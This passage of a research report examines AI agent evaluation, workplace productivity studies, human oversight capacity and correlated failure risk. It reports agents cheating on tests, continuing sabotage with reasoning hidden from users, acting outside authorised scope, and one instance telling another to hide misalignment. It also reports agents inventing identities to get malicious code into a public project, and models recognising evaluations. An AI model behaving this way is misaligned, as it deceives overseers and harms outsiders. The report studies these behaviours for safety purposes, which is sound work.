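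The same difficulty affects the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids.

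The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts. The second column below shows why for an invented model that solves four of ten tasks, fails two and cheats on four.

| Cheated attempts count as | Invented model's success rate | METR's time horizon for Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 of 10, or 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 4 of 6, or 67% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
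| Successes | 8 of 10, or 80% | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR normally uses the first method, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheated attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

It makes sense for a firm estimating its gain to count cheating as failure, because a faked result is worth nothing to it. But a government setting a risk limit on capability needs to know what Sol can do, and the 11.3-hour figure could understate that, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it had to rely on the long-run trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication,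 though METR reports that the review did not alter its conclusions.

Researchers can correct a score only for the cheating they detect. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short tasks but only 42% to 65% on the longer ones. An autonomous agent would also save a firm the most labour on long tasks, so the largest estimated gains are probably the least reliable.

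### Whether more capable systems misbehave more

Two of these experiments seem to conflict on how capability affects cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, while Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests. The task designs can explain the difference. No model could pass Zhong's altered tests honestly, so extra skill could only help it cheat. Zhao's tasks had honest solutions, which stronger models were more likely to find. If this explanation is right, a more capable agent will be more trustworthy on work it can do and less trustworthy on work it can't. A firm that gives each new model harder jobs may therefore never see the improvement in trustworthiness.

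Training affects how often models misbehave, as does capability. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7, though OpenAI's models showed less progress. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) compared ten model variants on a different set of misbehaviours and found rates from 22% to 98%. Versions trained to reason at length deceived people less than the standard versions did but openly broke rules in about 80% of cases, so a firm that tracked only deception would have recorded an improvement.

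In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had four Claude models act as research agents inside an AI company in 297 scenarios. Some of the research would have threatened the continued operation of the model doing it. AISI found no case in which a model began to sabotage the work unprompted.

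AISI then gave the models a work history in which an earlier agent had already started to sabotage the research. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as significantly more capable than its earlier models, actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview did continue, its reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Because the history was prepared for the test, these results are indirect evidence about ordinary use, though agents that share work may well inherit one another's mistakes. The zero for Opus 4.7 suggests that a developer can remove the behaviour, at least in the form AISI tested.

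OpenAI reports a similar improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The Next Web (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's testing, Astra never attempted to exceed its authorised scope, compared with 48% for Sol without safeguards. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary from an analyst firm, AISI, an outside tester, found that Astra still went out of scope in a minority of cases, even when the task spelled out the limits. The two sets of tests probably differed in difficulty and safeguards, so a zero rate in one does not imply a zero rate in the other.

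A lower rate of misbehaviour may not mean less harm, because people give better agents more to do. An agent that misbehaves in 2% of 1,000 tasks does so 20 times, while a successor that misbehaves in 1% of 5,000 tasks does so 50 times. Anthropic makes a related point about Mythos Preview, which people use more autonomously than earlier models and which is better at getting around restrictions.

### Wrong aims or inconsistent mistakes

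A system that pursues the wrong aim errs in the same direction each time, while one that is merely unreliable errs in many. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving models the same question at least 30 times and dividing the error into

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. Suppose a delivery costs £100. One agent estimates £120 every time, so its squared error of 400 is all bias. Another estimates £80 half the time and £120 the other half, so its squared error is also 400, but all of it is variance. A firm could get the right figure by averaging several of the second agent's estimates, but averaging would not reduce the first agent's error.

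Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The effect of model size varied. In one family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as inconsistent or more so on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and consider steady pursuit of a misaligned objective less likely.

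That forecast goes well beyond the data. Variance can make up a larger share of the error even as total error falls, and a question with a known answer gives a model little opportunity to pursue its own aims. The distinction is still useful in choosing safeguards. A firm can expose inconsistency by running a calculation several times and comparing the results, but it can't do this with an action such as a payment, which takes effect the first time.

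### Actions against real people in a UK test

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks on which it tests agents' hacking skills. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to solve a set problem such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI allowed access to the live internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of the runs an agent acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

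| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on somebody paying attention. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, although the unsanctioned actions had begun about three days earlier.

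The table suggests that Mythos 5 acted this way in 21% of its runs, but that figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so in other settings because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it had left in public.

AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete the task AISI had set them. In some runs, an error in the instructions implied that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the problem properly and went outside the exercise anyway. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had thought that models with alignment training wouldn't need one. The agents ignored a limit that every human participant would have taken for granted, but nothing in this account requires them to have had a secret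 aim.

### The objection that tests provoke the behaviour

A year before this incident, researchers at AISI itself had argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) that the evidence for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, was weak. They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts seemed to succeed until Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

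Summerfield and colleagues see similar prompting in experiments on AI. Researchers often tell a model to reach a goal "at all costs" and then give it one unethical way to do so. Bengio and colleagues cite tests with the same wording. A model that takes the unethical route may only be following instructions. In some experiments on sandbagging, the researchers had told the models to underperform. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model that is told to recommend one dessert, and then learns that another is better, may waver between them without anyone seeing it as a threat to humanity.

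They also object to the lack of comparison groups and the reliance on striking anecdotes. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out machines. The researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

The objection is strong against contrived scenarios, so their percentages cannot be read as forecasts. It is weaker against the newer experiments. Prasad and colleagues put no special pressure on their agents, made the shortcuts optional and included runs with an explicit warning for comparison. Ma and colleagues used ordinary commercial agents and compared runs with and without the tests. AISI concedes that its design partly enabled the behaviour in July, but it was not looking for deception and did not prompt it. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents' output reflected a belief that the people they contacted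 were fictional.

The experiments support the claim that agents often finish, or appear to finish, an assigned task by means their principal would reject. This is a narrower claim than the word "scheming" suggests, and AISI found no agent that turned against its task unprompted in the scenarios where it looked for one.

### When systems recognise a test

Although provocation makes tests overstate misbehaviour, tests can also understate it, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals in six models that separated test prompts from real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple classifier using those signals would identify the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. AISI found that all four Claude models in its sabotage study could reliably distinguish its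 scenarios from real use when asked.

Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results. A model that can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations does not necessarily detect when it is being tested, just as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't detect whether its own computer is indoors.

Researchers also disagree about whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a smooth mathematical relationship between the two across four model families. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) examined more sizes within each family, 11 models in all, and found no simple law. In some families the signal rose and fell, or weakened as models grew. Newer models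 are not always more aware. In an earlier round of tests, AISI found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness than Sonnet 4.5.

Finding no misbehaviour in tests may be weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. If n independent trials find no misbehaviour, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Treating AISI's 297 scenarios as independent trials gives an upper bound of about 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognised 80% of them as tests and always behaved well when it did. Only about 59 trials would then be informative, and the upper bound would rise to about 5%. If the model recognised every scenario, the tests would provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

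*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than Sol, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought this made its own tests of Astra considerably less useful. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so testers may be missing other cases where it recognises a test. This awareness may also have affected OpenAI's figures on Astra's better behaviour, although it is probably a smaller problem for those based on real coding tasks.

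In its work on Sol, METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because developers who can catch obvious faults might also catch worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would be more worried that training had taught it to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, one instance of Sol instructed another to conceal evidence of misalignment. A model that has learned to hide its faults could produce the same test results as one that behaves better. METR believes that telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally get before a release.

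## Field studies and surveys of gains and autonomy in firms

A firm deciding how much work to hand to AI agents needs to know how much the agents would add to its output and how closely its staff would watch them. Most measured evidence comes from software development, because coding tools record each change and who approved it. For other kinds of work, researchers have mostly surveyed executives, whose answers may not match what happens in their firms.

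### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer got merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging adds it to the main version, usually after a colleague has reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

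Active developers at the company submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may have caused part of that rise, so the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with the output of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with use.

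Developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average effect over all the months after a developer started range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

The number of pull requests is also a proxy. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not raise the count by cutting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The developers seem to have produced more code, though He and colleagues could not measure its value.

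Few firms should expect gains this large, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound. The company did not limit the use of AI tools and had many new projects, where AI raised output by 44%. In projects begun before 2022, the gain was only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. If AI accounted for about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests, as the main estimate implies, each extra pull request cost roughly $61 in fees to Anthropic. That is little compared with an engineer's pay, so paying colleagues to review the extra code may cost more.

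### From more code to more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gain through the stages between a merged pull request and a product that people use. They combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with usage data from Microsoft, which sells one of the tools. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

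| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers say they now do a day's work in minutes. They may well be right about the task and still release little more software.

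Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by weak links. Someone must still review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide when to release it, and AI has sped up these steps much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

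Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is finished output, A is the code that AI helps to produce and H is the human work that follows. All three start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Doubling H as well would double the output.

Once code is plentiful, a firm can gain more by speeding up human steps such as review than by buying a better agent. Skipping review saves the most time, so capability gain and control compete directly.

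In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data cannot show which. The study excludes software that companies build for internal use, where AI may have helped more.

### Few firms see the gain in their profits

In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on using AI. Eighty percent of respondents who used AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive. Only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Yet among respondents from firms with revenue above $1 billion, the share whose firms were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%, while in smaller firms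 it stayed at 22%.

The 37% covers firms of every size, so it isn't the success rate of the large firms that are scaling agents. It could also miss growth, because a firm where AI's contribution rose from 1% to 4% of profit would count as a yes in both years. Tinkoff and colleagues separately count "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of profit and call its value significant. That group stayed at about 6%, but this measure would also miss the example firm's growth, because 4% is below the threshold.

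A large gain on one task may barely affect profit. If invoices take up a fifth of a clerk's week and an agent halves that time, the clerk saves a tenth of the week. The firm's profit rises only if it cuts her hours or she uses the time for something that earns or saves money, and only if that gain exceeds the agent's fees. One respondent in five said that running costs had already limited their organisation's use of AI. If competitors buy the same agent, all the firms may have to pass the saving on to customers.

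Firms may also need time to reorganise. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms changed how they worked. McKinsey's high performers fit this account, since nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But there were only 92 of them, their profits may have paid for the redesign, and McKinsey sells advice on redesigning workflows.

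Executives' forecasts deserve more caution than their reports of the past year. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026, 14% said that it had.

### What executives say they allow

Executives describe themselves as cautious about autonomy. Daher, Fersht and Biswas (2026) surveyed 505 decision-makers at very large companies for *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*. All three work for HFS, a research firm, which produced the report with Infosys, which sells AI services.

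Only 16% of the executives surveyed said that their most advanced agent worked across the whole organisation, while 54% had confined theirs to one task or department. On sensitive data, 12% were comfortable with agents using it, 53% allowed access only for defined purposes, and the rest were stricter. Daher and colleagues describe the 12% as comfortable with "broad access", but the answer those executives chose was only about trusting agents to use sensitive data responsibly, not about how much data agents could use.

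The report also says 60% of companies use their most advanced agents for simple, rules-based tasks. About half of these chose a survey answer whose example was an agent that processes an invoice and routes it for approval. Such an agent could do considerable damage with the wrong permissions.

When Daher and colleagues asked executives what was holding back wider use, 44% chose unready data and infrastructure and 39% chose cybersecurity, while 27% chose staff anxiety or low trust in autonomous systems. These answers give little support to Das and Aryan (2026), who attribute firms' caution to fear of rogue agents in *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, a Business Standard newspaper article. Poor data may keep an agent confined for now, but once the firm fixes its databases, the agent will stay confined only if somebody has deliberately set another limit.

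Several technology executives quoted by Das and Aryan recommend deliberate limits. Amit Verma of the software firm Neuron7.ai suggests letting agents take some actions directly, requiring confirmation for others, and never giving them access to the rest.

Infosys, by contrast, has a commercial interest in arguing that firms are holding agents back and need to redesign their operations. In the survey, 59% of the most advanced companies, the "pioneers", were comfortable with agents using sensitive data, compared with 7% of companies still exploring. But HFS lists comfort with autonomous decisions as typical of pioneers, so this comparison cannot show that trusting agents makes companies successful. Pioneers are also only 6% of the sample, or about 30 companies.

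### What users allow in practice

Usage records show that people give AI agents more freedom than these answers suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

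Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. In terms of autonomy levels, this is a move from approver towards observer.

That is plausible, but people don't always interrupt because they have caught a mistake. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison also leaves out people who tried the product and gave up, so experienced users may have been more trusting from the start.

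The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The agent stopped by itself to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have asked at the right moments.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take about four that nobody could undo. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), although mistakes in complex work are usually harder to find. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone checked the results later.

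People are also handing over more valuable work. In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026, judging by what similar freelance jobs paid.

Anthropic's users mostly do software work and include people outside large companies, so their behaviour does not prove that the surveyed executives were wrong about their own firms. Both findings could be true of the same company, since its policy may restrict customer data while its developers turn off approval prompts on their own machines.

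### Reviewers with twice the work

The company that He and colleagues studied shows what happens to review when output grows faster than the number of reviewers.

| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
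| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The company's target was based on the number of merged pull requests, so it reflected the extra output but not the growth in unreviewed work.

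With lighter review, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is only weak evidence about rare, serious faults. A flaw present in one change in 50,000 would appear only about four times among the study's 196,212 pull requests, and might not cause trouble until much later.

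When He and colleagues compared work by the same developer in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. The decline in human review seems to have come from the volume of work rather than from reviewers treating AI code more lightly.

Studies of public code also find little visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Among these, pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas without AI such contributors waited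 longer.

Average review rates can hide the groups in which control is weakest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests a few very productive people caused it. Among "fleet operators", who appear to be people running many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

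### Whether people notice a dangerous request

A recorded approval does not show that anyone thought about the request. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of requests were dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

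Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the approval prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to perform poorly. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Bengio and colleagues report that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An engineer accountable for a wiped database might be more careful. But even a reviewer who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers would approve more than half of them.

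*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user approval played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. The reports cannot show how common such problems are, because people rarely write a report when nothing goes wrong.

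*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so a system that refers every action to a person can be less safe than one that refers only a few. The rates from Anthropic's experiment illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. If a filter sends the reviewer the 40 most suspicious actions, including 6 of the dangerous ones, and she catches 17% of those 6, she stops about one dangerous action a day. If she has to review all 1,000, her rate soon falls to 5% and she stops about one every two days.

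She would miss at least nine dangerous actions a day on average under either arrangement. A firm should therefore deny the agent any permission whose misuse the firm could not tolerate, even if a person has to approve each use.

### Keeping reviewers able to review

Firms may not notice that review has stopped working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation", the point at which agents produce more than people can examine, can pass unnoticed long before anything fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who only oversee a task lose the skill and familiarity they need in an emergency, as may have happened to the clinicians who became worse at finding tumours unaided. After a year without incidents, a firm could be more confident in its reviewers even though they have become less able to help.

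*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core weakness. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Companies that sell agents benefit commercially from that conclusion because fewer prompts make their products more pleasant to use, but the evidence on tired reviewers also supports it. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit the weakness by wearing reviewers down or giving them harmless-looking summaries.

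The Singapore Consensus lists other ways to involve people, including reviewing an agent's plan before it starts and flagging irreversible actions. Reviewing plans looks promising because Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users probably reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans. Approving a plan gives the firm control only if the agent follows it, so the firm still has to limit and monitor what the agent does.

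*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends measuring how well oversight works. A firm could copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally planting a dangerous-looking request that has no effect and counting how many reviewers refuse it. If the refusal rate fell, the firm could send its reviewers fewer requests, have them do some of the work by hand again, or withdraw some of the agent's permissions.

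## How risk changes with the number of organisations

A firm that tests its reviewers and limits its agent's permissions lowers its own risk. A government needs to know the total risk when a thousand firms use agents. It can't multiply one firm's risk by a thousand, because firms that rely on the same model or supplier can fail together, and agents at different firms can pass failures to one another.

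### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 firms use AI agents and that each firm has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one firm fails each year. If the failures are independent, meaning that one firm's failure makes another's no more likely, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

The chance that ten or more firms fail in the same year is only about one in nine million.

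Now suppose that a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a fault in a model that all of them use. Each firm's yearly risk is still 0.1% and the firms still average one failure a year between them, but there is now a 0.01% chance each year that all 1,000 fail together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes many organisations fail at the same time. The chance of a year without any failures rises from 37% to 41%, so a government that counted only such years would wrongly conclude that sharing a model had made firms safer.

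The next table shows how risk changes as more firms adopt the agent. The third column applies if failures are independent, and the last shows how many firms the shared fault would affect.

| Firms using the agent | Average failures a year | Chance of at least one failure | Firms that fail if the shared fault occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1,000 |
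| 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 10,000 |

The average number of failures grows in proportion to the number of firms. The chance of at least one failure grows more slowly, because it cannot exceed 100%. A fault that all the firms share is no more likely with 10,000 firms than with ten, but it does far more damage.

Damage can also grow faster than the number of firms that fail. If one payments company fails, its customers can use another, but if they all fail, employers may be unable to pay wages. Suppose a firm failing alone costs society £1 million, but each failure costs £20 million if all 1,000 firms fail at once. If failures are independent, they cost £1 million a year on average. With the shared fault, the average is £2.9 million, of which £2 million comes from an event that happens about once in 10,000 years.

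The earlier comparison of the government's six options used the same loss for each, although a serious event would probably cost more with 5,000 firms using the agent than with 1,000. The government rejected option F (1,000 firms, $12bn a year, 1% risk) because option D (5,000 firms, $20bn a year, 0.8% risk) was better on both counts. But suppose the loss is proportional to the number of firms, at $2,000bn under D and $400bn under F. After subtracting the expected loss, D is worth 20 − 16 = $4bn a year and F is worth 12 − 4 = $8bn. A government that compares only the probabilities of an event can therefore reject its best option.

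Individual firms have little reason to worry about shared faults, because each firm's own risk is 0.1% whether or not it shares a fault with the others. The extra damage from failing together is an externality. Firms also won't learn of the problem from experience in time, since ten years without a joint failure would rule out only a yearly chance above about 26%.

### A shared fault in ordinary software

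In July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries. These organisations had little in common except a supplier. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

An AI fault could be easier to deal with than the outage, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers could correct it for every customer at once. It could be harder because a crashed computer is obvious, while a faulty agent might keep working and pay the wrong suppliers for weeks. The outage is also a reason to send updates to a few customers first. Staged release is as useful for a small change to an existing agent as for a new model, because if a change reaches every firm on the same day, nobody can learn from the first failure before the others are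 affected.

### Different models that make the same mistakes

Buying from different developers helps firms avoid a shared fault only if the developers' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards of model test scores. They compared models in pairs and counted only the questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will usually agree on the right answer.

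| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Pairs' average agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports the 60% figure as a finding about more than 350 models, but the figure applies only to the smaller leaderboard.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies. On Helm, two models each one standard deviation above average accuracy agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. In the most extreme case described, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong,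 though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A firm that picks the best models from two rival companies may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Random guessing is a low bar, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might choose them too. The figures also don't show how often two models are wrong at the same time, which matters more for common-cause failure. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one comparison failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If the models' errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no question that every model failed, even if each model got half of all the questions wrong. Some of the 160 may be very hard, or have a mistake in the official answer. But on many of them the models favoured the same wrong option out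 of nine, so a firm that switched models would often have received the same wrong answer.

Shared mistakes also weaken safeguards that use one AI system to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. The judges accepted wrong answers when they would have made the same mistakes.

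Suppose an agent gets one payment in 100 wrong and a monitoring model misses one wrong payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one payment in 1,000 is wrong and gets through. If shared blind spots make the monitor miss half of the agent's mistakes, the figure rises to one in 200. A firm would not discover this by testing the monitor on another agent's mistakes.

All of this evidence comes from test questions and older models. An agent that pays invoices can look up information and correct itself, which might make shared mistakes less common. It can also act before anyone notices a mistake, so shared mistakes could do more damage even if they are less common.

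### Suppliers behind the models

Models that make different mistakes can still depend on the same supplier. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, examined this dependence in finance in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The report divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications that people use. Specialised chips are the most concentrated layer, and a few global companies, some of which also sell models, dominate cloud computing. If two banks use rival models that run on the same cloud service, one outage could cut off both banks' models. Less visible suppliers, such as a contractor that tests models for several developers, can create the same kind of dependence.

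Concentration becomes dangerous when firms use AI for essential work and cannot replace it quickly. The FSB found that financial institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently made limited use of it in critical functions at the time. It also found that avoiding the main suppliers is often impractical. Most institutions would struggle to pay for a model of their own or hire the people to build it, so they often have to either depend on an existing model or go without generative AI.

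Authorities know more about which suppliers firms use than about whether the firms' systems would fail together. Of the 28 authorities that responded to an FSB survey of its members, many asked financial institutions about AI from outside suppliers, but few collected data on whether AI systems at different institutions behaved alike in markets. Such data would help because a bank cannot tell whether its trading agent would sell at the same time as everyone else's, even though it can usually name its suppliers.

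In August 2026 the FSB (2026) published a warning from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the most advanced AI models, particularly their effect on cyber risk. He called on authorities to support safe release and deployment, and on financial institutions to make sure they could recover from an incident and that their critical suppliers were resilient. An attacker who finds a weakness in widely used software can exploit it at many banks at once, so a model that helps attackers find weaknesses faster adds to common-cause risk even at banks that don't use AI. An attacker or AI system that gained control of many firms' agents at once would have a similar effect.

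### How agents pass failures to one another

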